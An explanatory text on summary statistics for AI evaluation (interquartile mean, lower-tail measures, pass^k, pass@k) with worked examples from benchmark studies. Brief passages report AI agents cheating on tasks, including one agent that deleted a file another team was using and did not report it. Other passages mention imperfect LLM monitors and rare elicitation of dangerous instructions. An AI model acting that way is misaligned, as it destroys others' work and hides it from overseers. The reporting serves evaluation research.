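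Order matters in paired comparisons as well. Suppose systems F and G each make four runs, and each pair of runs starts from the same game level.

| Pair | F | G | F − G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The interquartile mean is 15 for F and 10 for G, so F appears to lead by 5 points. But the interquartile mean of the four paired differences is −5, which puts G ahead. The ordinary mean gives F a lead of 21.25 either way. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* warns about this discrepancy and takes the differences within each pair before averaging.

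### How the interquartile mean spread

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using rewards. In research on it, a run includes the training, so a summary over runs describes the learning algorithm rather than any one trained program. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of processor time, and most published comparisons use between three and ten runs per task.

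Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how unreliable this makes the results. They took five published algorithms and trained each one 100 times on every game in Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows two to three hours of play per game. They scaled the scores so that random play is 0 and an average human is 1. Then they repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100, to imitate researchers who had only a few.

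The usual summary for this benchmark was the median, over games, of each game's mean score. This median varied so much that researchers needed between 50 and 100 runs per game to draw reliable conclusions. With five runs, the 95 per cent interval for the lead of one algorithm, SPR, over another, DrQ, ran from −0.09 to 0.18. In one case the published medians had probably ranked two algorithms in the wrong order. The researchers also compared SPR with an artificially improved copy of itself. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to detect an improvement of 25 per cent and 100 runs to detect one of 10 per cent.

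The ordinary mean had a different weakness, which is that one very high score can raise it a lot. On a longer benchmark of 55 Atari games, two algorithms scored above 50 on the human scale in the game James Bond. That game adds more than 0.9 to each algorithm's mean, about as much as human-level play on 50 other games would.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean of the pooled runs from all games. Its intervals were much narrower than the median's, and it needed far fewer runs to detect improvements. It was also less biased: for SPR, its average value changed by only 0.006 between three runs and 100, compared with 0.05 for the median. However, this comparison changes two things at once, because the customary median averages each game's runs first, whereas the interquartile mean pools all the runs. With 26 games, the customary median depends directly on only the two middle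 games, while the interquartile mean uses half of all the runs. Its narrow intervals also don't show how close it is to the expected score.

Others have taken up the recommendation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) teaches the interquartile mean as an alternative to the mean, which outliers can distort, and to the median, which ignores the size of differences. The choice of measure often makes little difference. *PEARL* (2026), which compares algorithms that adapt to users' changing preferences, reports the same ranking of all its methods under the interquartile mean as under its main measure.

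The summaries sometimes disagree in larger comparisons. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour, using the interquartile mean and the *optimality gap*, the average shortfall below a target score, in this case expert level. An algorithm called ACT ranked first overall on both measures for continuous movement tasks. On the MuJoCo collection of simulated robots, however, an algorithm called IQL had the best interquartile mean and ACT the best optimality gap. Even when the two measures agreed, the ranking could change with the choice of datasets. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of ten datasets from the 57 for movement tasks, an algorithm other than ACT came first on both measures about a quarter of the time.

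*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of exploring simulated environments, scoring each by the fraction of the environment it covered over the course of training. The same method came first on every summary, but the summaries disagreed about one of its variants, which adds two signals together instead of multiplying them. The variant was second on the interquartile mean but fifth on the median because it had collapsed in some of its 20 training runs on the two hardest mazes. On one of those mazes, its mean coverage was 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

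Yang and colleagues explain that the interquartile mean trims these runs away while the median and the mean include them. Their median is the middle one of 13 environment means, and collapsed runs lower those means. The variant averaged 0.774 on a four-dimensional maze where the winning method averaged 0.939. If the variant had averaged above 0.87 there, its median would have been 0.869 instead of 0.825, enough for second place. The collapses would have affected a median of all the pooled runs much less.

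### Failures that trimming removes

Patterson and colleagues object to using the interquartile mean to reduce the number of runs needed on a single environment. They found rare but catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, some trained agents flew off into space. In Cliff World, some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. They argue that dropping such agents does not give a clearer picture of the algorithm, because it is "simply ignoring its shortcomings". Researchers who experiment on rats often exclude animals that perform badly, but Patterson and colleagues point out that biologists have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge to justify leaving out a run.

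The choice of summary can reverse a ranking. A system that scores 100 in 95 per cent of runs and −1,000 in the rest has a median and an interquartile mean of 100, but a mean of only 45. A system that always scores 90 ranks below it on the median and interquartile mean but has twice its mean. Trimming can also understate an improvement in reliability. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, developed a training method meant to prevent the failures that occur when a system reuses the same data intensively. Its lead over the older methods was larger on the mean than on the interquartile mean. They attribute this to the interquartile mean dropping the bottom quarter of scores, which contained the older methods' catastrophic failures.

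Some papers nevertheless use the interquartile mean in the way Patterson and colleagues criticise. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trims the runs on a single environment separately at every time step. A run that does well at first and then collapses can therefore count towards the early part of the learning curve but be left out of the later part.

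Patterson and colleagues accept the interquartile mean for collections of environments, which they report is the use its proposers intended. Almost every algorithm masters the Atari game Pong, and almost none makes progress in Montezuma's Revenge, so dropping the scores from these games loses little information about which algorithm is better. This argument holds only if the dropped scores come from the same games for every algorithm. Suppose two algorithms score 1 on 80 games out of 100, and on the remaining 20 the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.9. Both have an interquartile mean of 1, although their means are 0.80 and 0.98. A table of results for each task, like the one that revealed the collapses in *SUN*, shows whether this has happened.

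Trimming is also easier to defend for training runs than for repeated runs of a fixed system. A developer who trains ten networks and releases a good one can discard a network that collapsed and lose only computing time. But when a run of the finished system deletes files or loses money, the user has already been harmed.

Running more trials would settle many of these disputes where it is practical. About 5 per cent of DQN's training runs failed badly in an environment called PuddleWorld. Patterson and colleagues found that a set of ten runs there contained no failures about 60 per cent of the time, and that 30 runs were enough to estimate the mean accurately. For benchmarks where 30 runs would take too much computation, Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish every run's score, including those the interquartile mean leaves out.

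## The minimum, the lower tail and success on every run

The minimum uses only the worst run, which a trimmed average discards. An operator who could be ruined by one bad run has good reason to look at the low end of the distribution, but the minimum is rarely the best measure of it.

### Why the literal minimum rarely works

A system's true minimum is the lowest score it has any chance of getting, however small. When a language model samples at a temperature above 0, every token in its vocabulary has some probability at every position, so every possible text has some probability too, including one that earns the worst score the task allows. All such systems therefore have the same minimum on a given task, which makes it useless for comparing them.

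In practice, software often removes the least probable tokens before each draw, and number formats round the smallest probabilities to zero. A real system's true minimum may therefore be better than the worst possible score, but test runs can't establish this, because the next run may still score 0 however many have gone well. Only an analysis of the program itself could rule that out.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked language models for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. For many requests, the chance of a harmful answer was below 1 per cent but not zero, so a request that a model nearly always refused could still produce useful instructions if someone sent it often enough.

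The lowest *observed* score depends on the number of runs, because another run can lower it but never raise it. For system B, the chance that the lowest score is 0 is 30 per cent after one run, 83 per cent after five and 97 per cent after ten. Comparing systems by their worst runs is therefore fair only if each was run the same number of times. Otherwise, a developer who tests a system with more runs will tend to report a lower minimum.

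### Substitutes for scores on a scale

A *low quantile* replaces the lowest score with one near the bottom. The 10th percentile, for example, is the lowest score with at least a tenth of the probability at or below it. The *lower-tail mean*, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, is the average of a chosen fraction of the scores, starting from the worst. The *expected minimum of k runs* is the lowest score in a set of k runs, averaged over all the sets that could occur. With k = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as k grows it approaches the lowest possible score.

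For system A, which scores 55, 60 or 65 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, two runs both reach 60 with probability 0.75² and both reach 65 with probability 0.25². The expected minimum of two runs is therefore

55 + 5 × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25² = 58.1

For B it is 100 × 0.7² = 49. System C scores 50 in 90% of runs and 300 in the other 10%, so for C it is 50 + 250 × 0.1² = 52.5.

Another substitute, *pass^k*, is the probability that all k runs succeed. It applies directly to pass/fail tasks, but it requires a pass mark for scores on a scale. The last two rows of the table use pass marks of 50 and 65.

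| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| 10th percentile | 55 | 0 | 50 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 55 | 0 | 50 |
| Mean of the worst half | 57.5 | 40 | 50 |
| Expected minimum of two runs | 58.1 | 49 | 52.5 |
| Expected minimum of five runs | 56.2 | 16.8 | 50.0 |
| All five runs score at least 50 | 100% | 16.8% | 100% |
| All five runs score at least 65 | 0.1% | 16.8% | 0.001% |

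A has the lowest mean but comes first on every other summary that uses the scores themselves. With a pass mark of 50, A and C tie. At 65, B is by far the best because it either fails completely or clears the mark easily. The pass mark can matter as much as k.

A quantile does not reflect how bad the scores below it are. The system discussed earlier that scores 100 in 95 per cent of runs and −1,000 in the rest has a 10th percentile of 100, but the mean of its worst tenth of runs is −450. But a quantile, like the median, ranks systems in the same order however the tester stretches the score scale, while the order given by the lower-tail mean or the ordinary mean can change.

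The 5th percentile and the lower-tail mean also behave differently when a job has several stages. Suppose each of two independent stages scores 0 with probability 0.04 and 10 otherwise. The 5th percentile of each stage is 10, because zeros occur less than 5 per cent of the time. But at least one stage scores 0 in 7.8 per cent of jobs, so the 5th percentile of the total is 10. Adding the stages' percentiles gives 20, which is too optimistic. Adding their lower-tail means is never too optimistic, because the lower-tail mean of a total is never below that sum. In this example, the mean of the worst 5 per cent is 2 for each stage, which adds up to 4, and 9.7 for the total. If the stages always failed together, it would be 4 for the total too.

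All of these are harder to estimate than the mean, because few runs fall in the tail. With ten runs, the estimated mean of the worst tenth is just the lowest score. The expected minimum of k runs makes better use of the data if k is small, because the tester can take every group of k runs, note the lowest score in each and average these. For example, the eight game scores 0, 0, 5, 20, 30, 60, 100 and 1,000 form 28 pairs, and the average of the lower score in each pair is 14.8. The lowest score and the estimated 10th percentile are both 0.

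### Success on every run

On a pass/fail task, the lowest of k results is 1 only if all k runs succeed, so the expected minimum is the probability that all k succeed, known as pass^k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. A simulated customer might want to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair. The agent has to follow the company's written policy and use software tools to change the records. A run succeeds only if the final database exactly matches the single correct one and the agent's replies contain all the required information.

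Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits tasks where someone can check the attempts and keep the best, but a company can't do that once a refund has gone to the wrong customer. Yao and colleagues therefore wanted a counterpart, pass^k, which is the probability that all k runs succeed. GPT-4o, among the strongest models of 2024, succeeded on about 61 per cent of single runs in the shop, but its pass^8 was only about 25 per cent.

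If a task has success probability p and the runs are independent, pass^k for that task is p^k. The tester doesn't know p, but can estimate p^k from n runs, of which c succeeded:

1. From n runs it is possible to choose C(n, k) different groups of k runs, where C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!).
2. Of these groups, C(c, k) contain only successes.
3. Each group consists of k independent runs, so before the test it had probability p^k of containing only successes.
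4. The fraction of all-success groups therefore equals p^k on average, which makes it an unbiased estimate:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate is 0 if c is less than k. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.64. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this simpler method tends to overestimate because it amounts to drawing k runs with replacement, so one success can be counted twice as if it were two separate successes.

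Estimates of pass^k are also less precise than average scores. For a task with a success probability of 0.9 and 20 runs, the standard error of the average is 0.07, while that of pass^5 is 0.23 by Milletarì and Kundu's formula. Averaging over hundreds of tasks reduces the error enough to make the estimate useful, but a pass^5 estimate for one task is nearly useless without many more runs.

### Equal averages, different consistency

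The "even" benchmark described earlier, where every task has a success probability of 0.5, and the "split" one, where half have 0.9 and half 0.1, have the same average. Their values of pass^5 are

even: 0.5⁵ = 3.1 per cent

split: (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) / 2 = 29.5 per cent

Raising the average success rate to the fifth power gives 3.1 per cent for both, which is nearly ten times too low for the split benchmark. The reason is easiest to see for two runs, where

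pass^2 = (average of p)² + variance of p across tasks

The split benchmark has a variance of 0.16, so its pass^2 is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. For larger k the formula has more terms, but raising the average to the kth power still underestimates pass^k whenever tasks differ in difficulty.

The error can be large on real benchmarks. GPT-4o's 61 per cent in the shop, raised to the eighth power, is about 2 per cent, but the measured rate of success on all eight runs was 25 per cent. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools in several steps, the model Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.8 per cent of runs. The cube of that is 40 per cent, but the measured pass^3 was 58.8 per cent. Its pass@3 was 87.6 per cent, so it solved more than a quarter of the tasks in some runs but not in others.

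Hidden conditions shared by several runs have the same effect within a single task. If the hidden fault described earlier occurs on 30 per cent of days, each run succeeds with probability 0.7. Ten runs on ten different days then all succeed with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent, provided the fault occurs independently each day, but ten runs on the same day all succeed with probability 70 per cent. Testing on several days therefore gives the right figure only for a user who also spreads runs over several days. If runs hinder each other, for instance by competing for the same memory, p^k can instead be too high.

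*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models an agent's run as a chain of steps that ends in success or failure. One of its conditions for interpreting pass^k is that runs are independent and have the same distribution. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents' runs meet this condition and found systematic violations. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks, which ranged from those that would take a person less than five minutes to those that would take more than two hours. The ranking of the models changed considerably between the medium and the longest tasks.

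Which system ranks first can also depend on k. Suppose one system succeeds 80 per cent of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 60 per cent of the tasks and never on the rest. The first leads by 0.80 to 0.60 on single runs and by 0.64 to 0.60 on pass^2, but trails by 0.51 to 0.60 on pass^3. As k grows further, pass^k approaches the share of tasks on which a system never fails, so it has the same problem as the literal minimum.

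### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

*Thinkingbox* is one of the largest tests of consistency so far. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks, which are like those support staff handle in shops, hotels, insurance, banking and consulting. In one task, an employee with read-only access to an administration panel asks for permission to make changes, and the agent has to check the employee's role and existing access before acting. A run passes only if the final records are exactly right, with nothing missing and no unintended changes. For 30 of the tasks, the agent's last message must also meet certain requirements.

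| Model | Single-run success | pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 82 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 25.4% | 102 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra is fifth on single-run success but second on pass^20. Its single-run score is less than a point from Kimi-K3's, yet Astra passed 231 of the 507 tasks every time and Kimi-K3 only 68. Kimi-K3 passed 93.89 per cent of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, while Astra never passed 147 of them. Astra either always passed or always failed 378 tasks, compared with 99 for Kimi-K3. A company could find out which requests Astra handles and give it only those, but Kimi-K3 may well fail a request that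 it has already handled correctly several times.

Astra's fifth place on single runs is uncertain, because its 95 per cent interval is 54.3 to 62.3 per cent and overlaps its neighbours' intervals. On pass^20, its lead over the third-placed model is far larger than the intervals.

Li and colleagues calculated pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which tends to give too high a number. They chose this method because the unbiased estimate is 0 for any task with a failure in 20 runs, and so distinguishes poorly between weak models. Under their method, a task with 19 successes counts as 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. The unbiased estimate of pass^20 here is the share of tasks passed in all 20 runs. Using it lowers Kimi-K3's score from 17.6 to 13.4 per cent and Astra's from 46.9 to 45.6, though Astra is second by either method. The published figure for Claude Opus 5 already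 equals its share of tasks passed every time, so Li and colleagues may have calculated that one differently.

*SEATauBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the single-run success rate. If a run on a randomly chosen task has succeeded, this ratio is the probability that the remaining runs in the set succeed too. For sets of 20 runs on *Thinkingbox*, with the unbiased estimates, the ratio is 78 per cent for Astra and 23 per cent for Kimi-K3. The ratio should be reported with the success rate, since a system that always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the others has a perfect ratio of 1.

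Inconsistency is harmful on these tasks because failures are hard to notice. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed runs by 12 models. In 67 per cent of them, the agent had changed some records, received no explicit error from its last tool call and ended the conversation normally, so a customer would often have had no reason to ask again.

Errors in the test setup also lower pass^k more than they lower an average. If the setup wrongly fails one run in a hundred, a perfect agent's single-run success drops only to 99 per cent, but its pass^20 drops to 82 per cent. *Thinkingbox* counts connection errors and other system errors as failures. Its simulated customers also phrase their replies differently in each run and sometimes make claims that their instructions don't support. An automatic review flagged 6.3 per cent of the customers' follow-up messages for unsupported claims, although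 two human reviewers each confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. Some of the inconsistency between runs may therefore come from the customers rather than the agents.

### How many clean runs a low failure rate takes

A task that a model passed in all 20 runs may still have a substantial failure rate. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

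(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. At any higher failure rate, the test would have shown at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Twenty clean runs rule out only failure rates above 14 per cent, and a thousand rule out rates above 0.3 per cent.

Showing that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, it takes about 47,000. For jobs that take an agent eight hours, like those in *Accelerate Bench*, 30,000 runs would take 27 years of running time. These figures hold only if the runs are independent and have the same mix of situations as actual use.

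Even a rare failure becomes likely over enough runs. If a failure has probability f in each run, the chance of at least one in k independent runs is 1 − (1 − f)^k. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

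OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate of cheating, 0.8 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one case is 8 per cent in ten runs and 55 per cent in a hundred. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 8.0 per cent, which makes the chance 57 per cent in ten runs and nearly 100 per cent in a hundred.

These calculations treat every run as equally risky, but the published rate is an average over scenarios. An agent that cheats 20 per cent of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 also has a rate of 0.8 per cent. With that agent, the 55 per cent chance of seeing cheating in a hundred runs applies only to a user who meets all 25 scenarios at random. Someone whose work always resembles the one scenario would almost certainly see cheating, and someone whose work never does would see none.

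A run also counts as clean only if the tester would have noticed a failure. The UK's AISI uses a language model to search records of test runs for cheating. The search can miss cases, so AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. If a monitor catches half of failures, 30,000 apparently clean runs put an upper bound of 2 in 10,000 on the true failure rate, rather than 1 in 10,000.

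### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A popular language model answers far more requests in a day than any developer can test. Jones and colleagues therefore tried to predict rare failures from small tests in which none had occurred. For each request, they used the probability that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour, rather than a yes-or-no result. They call this the request's *elicitation probability*. Two requests may both draw a harmless answer, but if one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion, the first is a much stronger warning.

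Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method predicts how those grow as the number of requests increases:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every request in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of requests scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b.
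4. Extend the line to find the score that only one request in n would reach, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. The upper tail of many distributions has this shape. This means each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1 per cent have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1 per cent have at least 10⁻⁴. Moving to requests ten times rarer has multiplied the size of the exponent by two thirds, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it falls to 2.67 for the top request in 10,000, a probability of about 1 in 460, and to 1.78 for the top request in 100,000, a probability of about 1 in 60. A behaviour that the test would almost certainly have missed would then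 be a practical concern.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the rest. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72 per cent. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method is less reliable because ordinary requests largely determine its forecast for extreme ones.

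A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision. The method also relies on ten data points, so a different sample of test requests can change the forecast considerably. Estimating tiny elicitation probabilities by sampling answers takes many runs per request, so in most of the experiments Jones and colleagues instead calculated the model's probability of producing one particular harmful sentence or keyword. This leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

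The tests also covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the sample, and always with requests from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when earlier ones fail. The straight line holds only if the rarest failures continue the pattern of the more common ones. If a model misbehaves only when a request contains a certain phrase, and one request in a million contains it, a test of a thousand requests will almost certainly include no such request. The ten highest scores would then not reflect the problem, and the forecast would be too low however well the line fitted.

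## The maximum and success on at least one run

The argument for judging a system by its best runs is that one success proves the system can do the task. A failure proves less, because it may come from bad luck or poor conditions, such as an overloaded machine. An average that includes such failures would then understate what the system can do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to language models, treating a problem as within a model's potential scope if the model solves it in at least one of a fixed number of attempts.

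But luck can cause successes too. A pupil who ticks the right box without reading the question has shown no knowledge of the subject. One success is stronger evidence of skill when it was unlikely to happen without the skill and took few attempts.

### The best of several runs

The true maximum, like the true minimum, is useless for comparing language models, because almost any model has some chance of giving a perfect answer. The best observed score, like the worst, depends on the number of runs, so the natural summary is the expected maximum of k runs. *CEO-BENCH* plots each model's best run out of three, which estimates this quantity for k = 3.

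A less extreme choice is to average the better runs, much as a golf handicap depends on a player's better rounds.

| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| Mean of the best half | 62.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected maximum of two runs | 61.9 | 91 | 97.5 |
| Expected maximum of five runs | 63.8 | 99.8 | 152.4 |
| True maximum | 65 | 100 | 300 |

System C's lead grows quickly with k, because each extra run gives it another chance to score its rare 300. B and C tie on the mean of the best half, although B scores 100 in all of those runs and C scores 50 in four out of five of them.

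### Pass@k and how to estimate it

On a pass/fail task, the best of k runs scores 1 if at least one of them succeeds. The expected maximum is then pass@k, and Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, define it in this form. If the task has success probability p and the runs are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used the measure to test Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. In each HumanEval problem, the model writes a Python function from a description, and automated tests check it. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2 per cent within 100 attempts. On one of the problems, its success probability was only 0.005 per attempt, which gives a pass@100 of 39 per cent.

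The estimate from n runs, of which c succeeded, works like the one for pass^k, except that it counts failures. Of the C(n, k) different groups of k runs, C(n − c, k) contain only failures. This fraction equals (1 − p)^k on average, so subtracting it from 1 gives an unbiased estimate:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k runs failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1. With three successes in ten runs and k = 5, there are 252 groups, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

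A tester might instead put the observed success rate into the first formula, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832. Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased. It can count the same failure several times, so it tends to underestimate pass@k, just as it tends to overestimate pass^k.

The unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Hariri and colleagues note that its variance is especially high when k is close to n. When k = n, the estimate for each task is either 0 or 1.

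Pass@k and pass^k can rank the same two sets of results in opposite orders. The split benchmark has a much higher pass^5 than the even one, but its pass@5 is lower, at 70.5 per cent compared with 96.9 per cent. Half of the split benchmark's tasks have a success probability of 0.1, and five runs of such a task produce at least one success just 41 per cent of the time.

The best settings for a system also depend on k. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1 and 0.8 the highest pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, so a large set of them is more likely to include a correct one. If a developer reports each number at its best temperature, the two numbers are scores for different programs in Chollet's sense.

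### Successes that prove little

Someone who guesses among four options has a 25 per cent chance of being right on each attempt, and a 99.7 per cent chance of being right at least once in 20. More generally, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows for any success probability above zero. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model reached a pass@k of 100 per cent on one set of probability questions, from a collection of generated maths problems, with 8,192 attempts per question. The answers in the test took only 30 different values, so a program that picked one of those values at random on each attempt would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting the right one within 89 attempts.

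The objection that a system may succeed by guessing is much weaker when the answer is long. If only one 100-token text were correct and the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, a program that chose every token at random would need about 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts. Yue and colleagues concede that random sampling would eventually find any solution, but point out that their models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts. They also consider it nearly impossible to pass a full set of software tests by guessing.

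Because a short final answer to a maths problem could be a guess, they read the models' reasoning. Of 25 school maths problems that the untrained model had solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The same was true of five out of six harder competition problems. So for most of these problems, the model's rare successes were not all guesses, though the number of competition problems is small.

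Grading errors are a separate problem. If a grader wrongly passes one failed attempt in a hundred, a system that can never do the task still has a 63 per cent chance of at least one apparent success in 100 attempts. The same error rate raises its average score by only one percentage point.

Even a genuine success is useful only if someone can recognise it. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best attempt, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests. A programmer who wants a single suggestion while typing has no such oracle. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7 per cent of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5 per cent on at least one of 100 attempts. When the researchers selected one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the one whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model, it was correct 44.5 per cent of the time. This method captured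 about a sixth of the gain from repeated attempts, while a programmer who already has good tests can capture all of it.

### Raising the standard

Defenders of the maximum can answer some of these objections by fixing the number of attempts, k, before the test and using the same k for every system. This stops a developer from adding attempts until something works. It also produces a precise claim that another tester can check, such as "solves 70 per cent of the problems within 100 attempts".

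Evaluators can also count the time and work that the attempts take. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is two if p is 0.5 and 200 if p is 0.005. If each attempt takes an agent eight hours, 200 attempts take 1,600 hours, and someone has to check each result.

A third reply is to require a minimum success probability. Dragoi and colleagues propose *Cover@τ*, the share of tasks on which a system's success probability is at least τ. At τ = 0.2, Cover@τ is 100 per cent on the even benchmark and 50 per cent on the split one. At τ = 0.8, it falls to zero on the even benchmark and stays at 50 per cent on the split one.

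They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

When k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, and the result is the ordinary average success rate. As k grows, the weight moves towards the lowest thresholds. Thresholds below 0.1 have 41 per cent of the weight when k is 5, and those below 0.023 have 95 per cent when k is 128. A high pass@128 therefore shows mostly that the system has at least a small chance of success on many tasks, and gives little information about how often it succeeds on them.

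### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

These definitions matter in a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method of training language models. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and the training makes the correct ones more probable. This usually raises the average success rate, but researchers disagree about whether the trained model can do anything that the *base model*, the model before this training, could not.

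Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. Over one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 declined.

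Training can raise the average success rate while lowering pass@64. Suppose a base model has a 0.1 probability of solving each of 100 problems on a single run. Training raises the probability to 0.5 on 80 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 20. The average success rate rises from 10 to 40 per cent, but pass@64 falls from 99.9 to 80 per cent.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already produce, and adds no new reasoning. As evidence, they show that the base model already gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked only two problems. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written solutions raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k they show.

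Later studies also find that models lose the ability to solve some problems after training, but the net loss is often small. In *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 account of practical lessons from such training, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so the fall is just one problem, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion that training "does not expand" what a model can do. According to *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a standard method lost 6.3 per cent of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4 per cent. Deng and colleagues made 640 attempts at each of 60 competition problems with a base model, a version trained on a stronger model's solutions, and a third version that had reinforcement learning as well. Each model failed on some problems that another solved.

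In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) trained a model three times on difficult maths problems. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 25.1 per cent, while average pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 68.3 per cent, a change about as large as the typical difference between the three training runs. On an easier benchmark, pass@256 rose slightly.

Although the overall change was small, pass@256 fell by 39 points on problems that the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts but in fewer than one attempt in ten. Zhou attributes this to the small number of attempts used in each training step. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer to reinforce. Training on other problems still changes the model, which can lose the rare solution as a result. When Zhou held the model close to its original behaviour on such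 problems, pass@256 rose to 73.0 per cent and pass@1 to 29.0. The loss is therefore a defect of particular training methods, and developers can avoid at least some of it.

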